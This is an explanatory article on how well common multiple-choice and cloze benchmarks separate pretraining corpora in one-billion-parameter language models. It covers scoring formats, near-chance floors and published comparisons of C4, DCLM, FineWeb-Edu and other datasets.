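# Can MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and OpenBookQA tell pretraining datasets apart at one billion parameters?

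## What are these benchmarks, and why are they used to choose training data?

MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and OpenBookQA are public sets of test questions for language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. Researchers published them between 2016 and 2020 to measure how well machines handle school science, common sense, exam knowledge and stories. Teams now also use them to choose training data. They train a small model on each of several collections of text, give every model the same tests, and keep the collection whose model scores highest. They then use that collection to train much more expensive models, so it matters whether the small differences in score reflect real differences between the collections.

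### Pretraining and its vocabulary

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on 25 collections of text. The largest model has 1.18 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens in 69,369 adjustments, or steps, of about 1.4 million tokens each.

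Building a corpus, the text itself, means choosing the sources, deciding which pages to discard, removing duplicates and setting the proportions. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the AI company Hugging Face. They started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tested one step at a time, including which tool to use to extract text from the page code, how aggressively to delete near-copies and which filters to keep. One filter they tried, which drops lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, removed about 30% of all tokens by itself. They also built a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, from the pages that a classifier rated as highly educational.

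Training starts from random parameter values and uses the documents in a random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same corpus and different seeds produce slightly different models with slightly different scores. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which they can test like a finished model.

### Why developers try corpora on small models first

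According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), nobody can afford a full-scale run for every candidate mixture, so researchers train much smaller models and apply the results at full scale. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, describes doing the same. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute tests datasets on small runs and scales up the best options. It describes training 25 one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each as a typical small-scale experiment.

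Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a shared testbed for comparing corpora, put prices on the sizes. They give them in hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip:

| Model size | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |

At those rates, one run on each of 25 corpora takes 6,000 hours with the 1.4-billion model and 92,500 with the 6.9-billion one. The smallest model takes even less compute, but its results match the largest model's less closely. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data, scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.838 with scores at 6.9 billion. At 1.4 billion the correlation was 0.956, and doubling the size raised it only to 0.982. A model of about a billion parameters is therefore a reasonable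 compromise, which partly explains why the size is so common.

Models labelled "1B" vary in size, and the number of tokens they are trained on varies a great deal. A common yardstick is the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found to be close to the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Penedo and colleagues stayed near it, using 1.71 billion parameters and about 28 billion tokens for most of their filtering tests. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for changing the data mixture during training, also stayed close, with one billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. *Dolma* (2024) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, stopping there because running every comparison to completion would have been too expensive. Magnusson and colleagues chose 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, treating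 their model as exactly one billion parameters. Developers now favour such long training because a small model trained on more text takes less computing to run afterwards than a bigger one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens for a similar reason, noting that modern models often get ten times the Chinchilla amount or more. A score "at 1B" may thus come after 25 billion tokens or after 210 billion, and results from one end of that range may not hold at the other.

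Billion-parameter models serve as stand-ins for larger models in some studies and as the target in others. Li and colleagues use them as stand-ins. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for mixing data sources, uses models of 30 million parameters to predict results at one billion, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 between the two. DataDecide also treats one billion parameters as the target size. It shows how well smaller runs predict the ranking at 1B, but doesn't test whether that ranking holds at 70B.

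### The tests

Multiple-choice questions can test a freshly pretrained model even if it cannot yet write a sensible answer. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns, either to the letters A to D or to the full text of each answer. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing pretrained models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) observe that mathematics, coding and free-form writing give less useful signals for small models and early in training, which is one motive for using multiple-choice questions.

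Penedo and colleagues tried out tests and looked for ones whose scores differed little between runs on different samples of the same corpus, rose fairly steadily during training, and were above chance at this size. Their selection included MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) still judges models of one and three billion parameters on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, but by the probability the model assigns to the right answer rather than the share of questions answered correctly.

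The examples below are invented, in the manner of each test.

**MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from practice exams and other free sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). A question might be: *If shoppers treat tea and coffee as substitutes and coffee becomes more expensive, will demand for tea rise, fall, stay the same, or vanish?* Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8%. The original paper lists 14,079 test questions, but the version used today has 14,042.

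**ARC**, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its 7,787 questions come from science tests for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) tried two simple programs on every question. One searched a large body of web text for the answer, and the other looked at which words tend to occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy. The split therefore reflects difficulty for those programs, which only roughly matches difficulty for children. An easy question might be *Which tool measures temperature?*, with a thermometer among the choices. A challenge question might be *Why does a wet shirt dry faster on a windy day?*, where the wrong answers also mention air and water. The test sets hold 2,376 easy and 1,172 challenge questions. Nearly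 all have four options and a few have three or five, so random guessing would score 25.02% on average.

**HellaSwag** tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a scene. For example, after "A man cracks two eggs into a hot pan. He...", the right ending might be "stirs them as they set" and a wrong one "folds the pan into his pocket." The openings come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) generated the wrong endings by machine and kept those that fooled a classifier but not human readers. People get more than 95% right, and guessing gets 25%. The validation and test sets have about 10,000 items each. Researchers usually report results on the validation set (10,042 items) because its answers are public.

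**OpenBookQA**, or OBQA, resembles an open-book exam in elementary science. Each question combines a fact from a "book" of 1,326 facts with everyday knowledge. For example, *Which of these would complete a circuit: a rubber band, a paper clip, a wooden peg, or a drinking straw?* requires the fact that metal conducts electricity and the knowledge that paper clips are metal. Evaluations of language models usually leave out the book. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) estimates human accuracy at about 92%. The test set has only 500 questions, each with four options, so guessing gives 25%. But the answer choices leak information. Simple baselines trained on the dataset, including one that ignored the question text, scored as high as 48%.

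**LAMBADA** gives the model a passage from a novel with the final word missing, and the model must supply that word without any options to choose from. A passage might read: *Marta hid the key under the blue flowerpot before she left. An hour later her brother rang, locked out and cold. She told him to look beneath the...* The last sentence alone could end with "doormat", but the first sentence shows that the missing word is "flowerpot". Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the full text and nobody in a group of up to ten could guess it from the last sentence. Random guessing scores 25% on the other tests but much less on LAMBADA, so a model that scores 25% on LAMBADA has learned something. Picking a random word from the vocabulary scores 0%, a random word from the passage 1.6%, and a random capitalised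 word from the passage 7.3%, because nearly half the missing words are names.

| Benchmark | Options | Items in common use | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 14,042 | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 2,376 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 1,172 | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 10,042 (validation) | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 500 | 25% |
| LAMBADA | none | 5,153 | 0% to 7.3%, by method of guessing |

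These sizes matter when scores are close. One percentage point on MMLU is about 140 questions. On OpenBookQA it is five.

Not everyone uses all the questions. Gu and colleagues sample 1,000 items each from ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, arguing that a larger sample matters little compared with prompt wording and similar choices. Magnusson and colleagues follow the same standard but use the full sets to reduce variation. The full sets seem better for comparing corpora. The models being compared get the same prompt, so its wording no longer outweighs everything else, and the extra questions take little compute compared with training.

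LAMBADA is not among DataDecide's ten tasks or on the FineWeb list, so there is less evidence about how well it ranks corpora than for the others.

### What it means to tell two corpora apart

A fair comparison needs two models that differ only in their corpus. Li and colleagues complain that published comparisons often don't meet this condition, since the model with the better data may also have had a better architecture, a better training schedule or more compute. Penedo and colleagues held these factors constant, training models with the same design and parameter count on the same number of tokens. They also trained two models per corpus, each with a different seed and random sample of the text, and compared the averages.

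Even then, the gap between two scores mixes two things. Write μ_A for the average score that corpus A would give over many training runs, and e_A for the luck of one particular run. Then

observed gap = (μ_A − μ_B) + (e_A − e_B).

A benchmark distinguishes the corpora when the score gap caused by the data is large enough compared with the random variation between training runs that it would reappear if both models were retrained with new seeds. One model will nearly always score higher in a single pair of runs, because exact ties are rare, so a higher score alone is not evidence that the benchmark distinguishes the corpora.

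Whether μ_A and μ_B differ depends on the benchmark as well as on the corpora. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), the retrospective of a competition on testing models early in training, describes one-billion-parameter models trained on two corpora, one of plain web text and one rich in science and code. The two sets of models scored similarly on HellaSwag, but a version of MMLU that scores the full answer text separated them clearly.

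A team that must pick one corpus cares mostly about whether the corpus that won its experiment really has the higher average, and decision accuracy measures this. Magnusson and colleagues take every pair of corpora, name as the true winner the one with the higher mean over three seeds at 1B, and count how often an experiment that uses less compute picks the same one. Each pair has a winner under this rule, even when the two means are almost identical, so a wrong guess on a near-tie, where the choice hardly matters, counts as much as a wrong guess on a large gap.

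The last question is whether the gap matters for the larger model the team intends to build. A difference that is real and repeatable at one billion parameters can still shrink or reverse in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trend lines of their corpora cross frequently between 4 million and one billion parameters, but found it hard to tell which crossings were real and which came from noisy scores.

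## Why do small models score near chance on some benchmarks?

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test may have learned nothing about the subject, or it may have learned something that the test's format keeps from showing in the score. Both happen at around one billion parameters. A test's format is much easier to change than its difficulty, so it helps to know which is the cause before concluding that two corpora are equally good.

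### One question scored in two ways

Gu and colleagues explain the two usual formats with an ARC-Easy question: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In letter format, the prompt contains the question, followed by the options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters. If the model gives A a probability of 0.19, B 0.30, C 0.27 and D 0.15, its answer is B. B is iron, the correct answer, so the question counts as right.

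In cloze format, the prompt shows the question and the word "Answer:" and leaves out the options. The tester adds each answer text in turn and works out how probable the model finds it. For an answer of several tokens, that is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Testers add logarithms instead of multiplying. For an answer *a* with tokens a₁ to aₘ, after a question *q*:

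ln P(a | q) = ln P(a₁ | q) + ln P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + ln P(aₘ | q, a₁ … aₘ₋₁)

Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whatever their content. Testers therefore often normalise the sum, dividing it by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. Another method subtracts the log-probability that the model assigns to the same answer when the prompt is only the word "Answer:", without the question. The result, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

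The table applies all four rules to the question about the Earth's core. The probabilities are invented, and the character counts include the space before the word, as in Gu and colleagues' standard.

| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Plain sum | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 2 | 7 | −5.6 | −2.80 | −0.80 | 4.4 |
| iron | 1 | 5 | −3.0 | −3.00 | −0.60 | **6.0** |
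| magma | 2 | 6 | −3.5 | **−1.75** | **−0.58** | 5.0 |
| quartz | 2 | 7 | −6.3 | −3.15 | −0.90 | 3.7 |

The same model answers iron under the plain sum and PMI, but magma when the sum is divided by the number of tokens or characters. Dividing keeps short answers from winning too often, but it can also make a short answer lose when it is right, as it does here.

The choice of scoring rule can have a large effect on real models' scores. Gu and colleagues found that Pythia-1B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, scored 20.2% on OpenBookQA with the plain sum, 28.6% per character, 30.4% per token and 40.4% with PMI. On ARC-Easy, the same model scored lower with PMI (56.5%) than per character (63.4%). After trying all four rules on fifteen models, they chose PMI for ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where the answers often contain unexpected words, and the per-character rule for MMLU,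 ARC-Easy and HellaSwag.

### From the answer to its letter

Letter format requires a model to know the answer and also to produce the letter listed beside it, an ability that researchers call symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that requires almost nothing else. The prompt states a fact such as "Corn is yellow", asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. When the options were left out and the models had to write the colour, every model was right every time, but some of the same models did badly when they had to give the letter. Those models could copy the answer from the prompt, so the failure must lie in the step from the word to the letter.

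Wiegreffe and colleagues ran each question in four versions, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that always picks B therefore scores exactly 25%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked inside models that can answer with letters. They gave a model the same question twice, with the right answer first at A and then at B. They then reran the A version, replacing the model's internal state at one layer with the state from the B version. If the output switched to B, that layer carried the choice of letter. In a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2 with 32 layers, the switch happened at layer 24. Across the models they studied, the choice depended on one to three middle layers, mainly on the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. These results suggest that answering with letters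 relies on particular parts of the model, but they come from models that succeed, so they don't directly show what is missing in one that fails. The researchers also used the colour test to narrow down when during training the 7-billion-parameter model acquired the skill.

Gu and colleagues saw something similar on MMLU. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from Ai2 scored at chance in letter format for roughly its first 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. After that, the letter score climbed past the cloze score. Comparisons of corpora at 1B parameters typically stop at about 100 billion tokens, long before this model's letter score began to rise.

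Their results for small models, with five worked examples in every prompt, show how much of a model's ability the format can hide. Each cell gives the letter score first and the cloze score second, in percent.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 / 31.1 | 24.0 / 63.4 | 24.1 / 31.4 | 23.6 / 48.0 | 26.0 / 40.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 26.6 / 33.4 | 25.4 / 68.3 | 25.3 / 38.6 | 24.6 / 65.2 | 28.0 / 47.6 |
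| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.2 / 33.6 | 24.3 / 69.5 | 26.4 / 38.1 | 26.2 / 60.8 | 25.6 / 45.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 / 37.1 | 69.6 / 75.3 | 50.6 / 47.3 | 52.4 / 70.3 | 56.6 / 51.0 |

On HellaSwag, the top three models' letter scores are within 2.6 points of each other, while their cloze scores are spread over 17.2 points. TinyLlama has the highest letter score, but OLMo-1B has the highest cloze score by more than four points. Judged by letter scores alone, the three models would seem about equally good.

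StableLM2-1.6B is the exception, and it shows that a small model can learn to use letters. Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, also does better on MMLU with letters, at 45.3%. The original OLMo-7B is much larger, yet it scores only 27.0% on ARC-Easy in letter format, compared with 78.9% in cloze format. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can use letters, and the amount and kind of training must matter a good deal. For the short training runs that concern corpus builders, though, Heineman and colleagues report that their models of up to one billion parameters score at chance on multiple-choice benchmarks in letter format, which is why they ran both formats.

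### A competition to find better early tests

Researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi designed a competition on this problem for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, described in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou et al., 2025). They trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, each size in a deep version with many layers and a wide version with fewer, larger layers. Training ran to one trillion tokens. Entrants received the checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens and had to submit a set of science questions, with a scoring method, that would give useful results that early in training. The organisers withheld the later checkpoints so that nobody could tune a test to them.

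Half of each entry's score depended on what the organisers called signal quality, which is the average of two numbers. The first is the rank correlation between training time and benchmark score, which is high when the score keeps rising and counts as zero when the trend is falling. The second is the correlation between each score and the scores a few checkpoints earlier, which is high when the curve is smooth.

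In letter format, MMLU was close to useless by this measure. TII reports that the smaller models scored around 25%, with no clear order between sizes or architectures. Only the wide 3-billion-parameter model pulled clearly ahead, at about 180 billion tokens. The organisers then changed only the format, dropping the options from the prompt and scoring each answer's text as a continuation. In this cloze version, scores rose steadily during training, and the larger models scored higher than the smaller ones. MMLU's signal quality rose from 0.285 to 0.959, compared with 0.832 for ARC-Easy, 0.894 for LAMBADA and 0.992 for HellaSwag.

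A smooth rising curve shows that a test tracks learning, but not that it can separate corpora. HellaSwag has the smoothest curve, yet cloze MMLU distinguished the web-only and science-rich corpora. The models in that comparison have one billion parameters according to the proposal's text, but half a billion according to the plot's caption.

The competition also scored how well each benchmark separates models trained on different corpora. This score was worth 40% of the total, but it is hard to interpret. The published formula is the average difference in accuracy between two 1B models, one trained on each corpus. Cloze MMLU gets 0.384, which would mean a gap of 38 points. That is implausible when comparable models score little more than 30% in total, so the organisers must have applied a rescaling that the formula omits. Letter-format MMLU gets 0.400, slightly more than the cloze version,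 even though its curves are mostly noise. The case for the cloze format rests on the curves rather than on this score.

Even with the cloze format, two models can be too close to rank. The organisers checked whether the architecture that led on cloze MMLU between 100 and 200 billion tokens still led at later checkpoints. It always did at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at one billion it led at only 51% of them, about what a coin toss would give.

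Of 128 registered teams, 12 submitted an entry that passed the automatic checks. Two of the winning teams, Morai and Noor, started from cloze MMLU, removed questions on which the models made no progress, and replaced accuracy with measures based on the models' probabilities.

### What a floor does to the gap between corpora

A simple model of guessing shows why a score near chance is such a problem for comparing corpora. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and the chance level is *c*. Then

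accuracy = c + (1 − c)k.

If models trained on two corpora can answer 10% and 14% of MMLU questions without guessing, their scores with c = 0.25 are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 32.5% and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.14 = 35.5%. The gap is 3 points, or about 420 questions.

Now suppose only a tenth of that knowledge shows in the letter format. The effective shares are 1% and 1.4%, the scores are 25.75% and 26.05%, and the gap is 0.3 points, or about 42 questions. A score near 26% on 14,042 questions has a sampling error of about 0.37 points from the choice of questions. The models' knowledge differs as much as before, but the gap between their scores is smaller than the sampling error of a single score.

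The scores in the table above support the figure of a tenth. Solving the formula for *k* gives k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). OLMo-1B's cloze score on MMLU corresponds to knowing 11.2% of the answers and its letter score to 2.1%, so roughly a fifth of that knowledge shows in letter format. For TinyLlama it is about a seventh. On ARC-Easy, OLMo-1B's cloze score corresponds to knowing 58% of the answers, and less than a hundredth of that shows in letter format. Even the small excess over 25% may not be knowledge, since a model that picks one letter more often than the others can land slightly above or below chance when the right answers aren't spread perfectly evenly.

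The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. Real models can also rule out one option or systematically prefer a wrong answer, and a model that favours wrong answers can score below the 25% expected from guessing. Pythia-1B scores 20.2% on OpenBookQA with the plain sum, which would make *k* negative.

### Questions that are too hard in any format

Answer letters don't explain every near-chance score. *PolyPythias* (Oskar van der Wal, Pietro Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size using different seeds. All of the models stayed at chance on ARC-Challenge, the logic test LogiQA, and WSC and WinoGrande, which ask what a pronoun or a blank in a sentence refers to. They beat chance on ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and SciQ (school science questions).

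Small models probably score near chance on ARC-Challenge because the questions are too difficult for them. By design, it leaves out questions that simple word associations could answer, and a very small model may have little else to go on. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation with ten seeds per size. Letter format is also unlikely to be the cause, because the EleutherAI software that the researchers used scores the text of each answer, rather than its letter, on both parts of ARC.

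At one billion parameters, this kind of model scores only slightly above chance. Pythia-1B, from the family that the *PolyPythias* runs extend, scores 26.1% on ARC-Challenge when answers are ranked by summed log-probability and 31.4% when they are ranked by PMI. Other 1B models reach 38%, so the test can still show differences between corpora at that size, but weaker models have little knowledge for it to measure.

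### What the cloze format costs

Most teams report MMLU for large models in letter format, so a corpus chosen by cloze scores was selected on a different test from the one used to evaluate its large model. The cloze format also understates the ability of strong models. Gu and colleagues measured Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in cloze format and 93.7% with letters. HellaSwag is an exception because choosing the ending of a scene is already a continuation task, and even Llama3-70B scores slightly higher on it in cloze format. If a corpus with many quiz pages taught models to use letters sooner, cloze scores would not show that advantage.

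Some questions no longer work when the prompt omits the answer choices. "None of the above" makes no sense as an answer if the prompt lists no other choices. The question about the Earth's core has a milder form of the problem, since it asks "which of the following materials" without listing any.

The scores also depend on how long the answers are and how the tester corrects for length, and the correction can change which model comes out ahead. On OpenBookQA, TinyLlama beats OLMo-1B by 34.8% to 33.0% when the tester divides by the answer's length in characters, but OLMo-1B wins by 47.6% to 45.0% with PMI. These gaps are 9 and 13 questions out of 500, so luck may play a part, but only the scoring rule differs between the two comparisons. In the competition, Team Morai's filter for informative questions tended to throw out those with long answers. Another team, Shaikespear, found that longer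 items gave higher accuracy on MMLU and lower accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

Prompt wording has a smaller effect. When Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, three of the five worked examples, or both, Pythia-1B's cloze score on OpenBookQA ranged from 37.6% to 40.4%. Its score on ARC-Easy varied by less than a point. If models trained on two corpora are tested with the same prompt, most of this effect is common to both scores, although the models may not respond equally to a change in wording.

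Gu and colleagues run both formats and keep the better score for each model and task. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on its OLMo 2 models, follows the same rule. The rule suits a table that covers both weak and strong models, but it is risky for comparing corpora. If one model has just begun to answer by letter and the other hasn't, their scores come from different tests. This rarely happens at 100 billion tokens, where the cloze score will nearly always be higher. It can happen in longer runs, so it is safer to choose one format and one normalisation rule before looking at any scores.

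## How far do different corpora move the scores?

In cloze format, most one-billion-parameter models score above chance on the five benchmarks, so differences between corpora can show. Changing the corpus can move a 1B model's score by 11 points on ARC-Easy but by only one point on HellaSwag.

### The 25 corpora in DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three seeds per combination. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours. The team ran all three seeds to completion at one billion parameters, but cut the second and third runs short at smaller sizes to save compute.

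The researchers tested the fully trained models in cloze format on ten benchmarks: MMLU, both parts of ARC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), SocialIQA (social situations) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The models beat a trivial baseline on all of them except BoolQ.

Many of the corpora are variations on a few starting points:

| Starting point | Versions | How the versions differ |
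|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, Ai2's mixture of web pages, code, papers, Reddit and other sources | 5 | Complete; without code; without code and maths; without Reddit; without Flan, a set of instruction exercises |
| Dolma 1.6++ | 1 | Older Dolma plus sources from version 1.7 |
| C4, web pages from a crawl of April 2019 | 1 | |
| Falcon RefinedWeb, filtered harder than C4 | 1 | |
| Falcon plus Dolma's web pages | 5 | Unfiltered, or the top 10% or 20% under several quality classifiers |
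| DCLM-Baseline, the web corpus from Li and colleagues | 7 | As released, or filtered again with various classifiers and thresholds |
| FineWeb-Pro and FineWeb-Edu | 2 | Different ways of cleaning or selecting FineWeb pages |
| DCLM-Baseline mixed with Dolma 1.7 | 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM-Baseline |

These 25 corpora form 300 pairs. By a rough count, 50 of the pairs are closely related corpora, such as two versions of Dolma or a mixture and one of its components. Corpora such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, by contrast, differ in page age, cleaning and filtering.

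The DataDecide paper doesn't list the scores of individual corpora, but Heineman and colleagues plotted the training curves of its models. At one billion parameters, the 25 corpora end up with similar scores on HellaSwag. Their scores differ more on ARC-Challenge, but they also vary more from one checkpoint to the next. Two other experiments give scores for named corpora.

### C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu at one billion parameters

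In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained one 1.33-billion-parameter model on each of three corpora, using 26 billion tokens per corpus. The prompts contained no worked examples. For LAMBADA, the researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They found that the percentage of missing words predicted correctly was too noisy to separate the corpora in this experiment. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

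| Benchmark | C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.4 | 25.0 | **25.9** | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 54.6 | 63.2 | **65.9** | 11.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.5 | 27.7 | **31.8** | 7.3 |
| HellaSwag | **41.3** | 40.8 | 40.2 | 1.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 20.0 | 22.6 | **26.6** | 6.6 |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 15.3 | **9.8** | 20.7 | 10.9 |

The 11.3-point gap on ARC-Easy amounts to about 270 questions, and the 1.1-point gap on HellaSwag to about 110. The 6.6-point gap on OpenBookQA amounts to only 33. The MMLU scores are all close to chance (25%), and the C4 model's is below it, so the gap there may have little to do with knowledge. Kim and colleagues dropped MMLU from a later experiment because every model scored within about a point of chance.

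No corpus wins everywhere. FineWeb-Edu is best on school science and worst on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, where C4 and DCLM lead.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 402-million-parameter model on the same 26 billion tokens, so these gaps can be compared with the effect of model size. On ARC-Easy, the small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 62.4%, while the 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on C4 scored 54.6%. Switching the small model from C4 to FineWeb-Edu therefore raised its score more than tripling the parameters on C4 did. On HellaSwag, model size had the larger effect. The larger model scored 3.4 to 3.8 points higher on every corpus, while the choice of corpus made a difference of about one point.

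A gap of one point or less can still be repeatable. Kim and colleagues drew several samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each corpus and trained a 402-million-parameter model on each sample. In each of the first four draws, C4 scored highest on HellaSwag, followed by DCLM and then FineWeb-Edu, although C4 led FineWeb-Edu by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. HellaSwag has over 10,000 questions and its scores vary little between runs, so it can show consistent differences that are too small to matter much in practice.

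### Longer training and more corpora

Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) compared eight corpora in *Open-sci-ref 0.01*, a set of reference models from the open-research group LAION and its partners. The models had up to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on up to one trillion tokens. They were tested on MMLU in letter format with five worked examples, on ARC and HellaSwag with ten, and on LAMBADA and OpenBookQA with none. The table gives accuracies in percent for 1.7-billion-parameter models, including two that Hugging Face trained for its FineWeb study. Nemotron-CC-HQ is an Nvidia corpus that mixes web pages with text written by language models.

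| Corpus | Trained by | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Hugging Face | 350B | 25 | 66 | 32 | 64 | 56 | 30 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face | 350B | 25 | 77 | 46 | 62 | 50 | 37 |
| C4 | Nezhurina and colleagues | 300B | 26 | 67 | 34 | 68 | 59 | 40 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Nezhurina and colleagues | 300B | 26 | 75 | 44 | 63 | 52 | 42 |
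| FineWeb-Edu | Nezhurina and colleagues | 1T | 26 | 76 | 47 | 67 | 54 | 43 |
| DCLM | Nezhurina and colleagues | 1T | 24 | 76 | 44 | 70 | 68 | 40 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Nezhurina and colleagues | 1T | 50 | 80 | 51 | 72 | 60 | 43 |

Two teams with different training set-ups thus found the same pattern as Kim and colleagues. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu score 8 to 14 points higher than models trained on C4 on the two parts of ARC, but 2 to 5 points lower on HellaSwag and 6 to 7 points lower on LAMBADA. These differences don't show up in the average over the eight tests that Nezhurina and colleagues used to check their set-up, which was 54.8% for their C4 model and 54.9% for their FineWeb-Edu model.

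The C4 rows also show why comparing corpora requires a common training set-up. On OpenBookQA, Hugging Face's C4 model scores 30%, while that of Nezhurina and colleagues scores 40% with slightly less training. This 10-point gap between models trained on the same corpus is larger than the gap either team found between C4 and FineWeb-Edu on that test. On ARC-Challenge, increasing training from 300 billion to one trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu added 3 points, while replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu at 300 billion tokens added 10.

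Nemotron-CC-HQ came first on the average of all eleven tests, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The leading corpora kept the same order from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gaps between them were larger at 1.7 billion than at 1.3 billion and below. CommonCorpus, a multilingual collection not filtered for English, did worse than the corpora prepared for English training.

### Why do educational pages help on ARC and not on HellaSwag?

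ARC questions use words like "molecule", "erosion" and "orbit", which are common on educational pages. HellaSwag's scenes are about everyday activities, and the general web has a lot of text about those. Kim and colleagues tested how much of the difference in scores between corpora is due to this kind of vocabulary match.

They counted how often each word occurs in a test, giving a frequency Q(w) for every word w, and how often it occurs in a corpus, giving P(w). Their measure, unigram cross-entropy (UCE), is

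UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where the sum runs over all the words in the test. A corpus in which the test's words are common gets a low value.

Suppose a test contains only the words "the" and "molecule", in equal numbers. In corpus A, "the" is one word in 16 and "molecule" is one in 4,096. The logarithms are 4 and 12 bits, so UCE is ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8 bits. In corpus B, "the" is equally common, but "molecule" is one word in 16,384, or 14 bits, so UCE rises to 9 bits. Each additional bit means that the test's words are, on average, half as frequent in the corpus.

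The real differences are smaller. For ARC-Easy, UCE is 11.19 bits with FineWeb-Edu, 11.55 with DCLM and 11.65 with C4, so a typical ARC-Easy word is about 1.4 times as frequent in FineWeb-Edu as in C4. For HellaSwag, C4 has the lower UCE, at 11.04 bits against 11.20 for FineWeb-Edu. On each of the six tests tabulated above, the corpus with the lowest UCE had the best score in the 1.33-billion-parameter experiment, and the corpus with the highest UCE had the worst.

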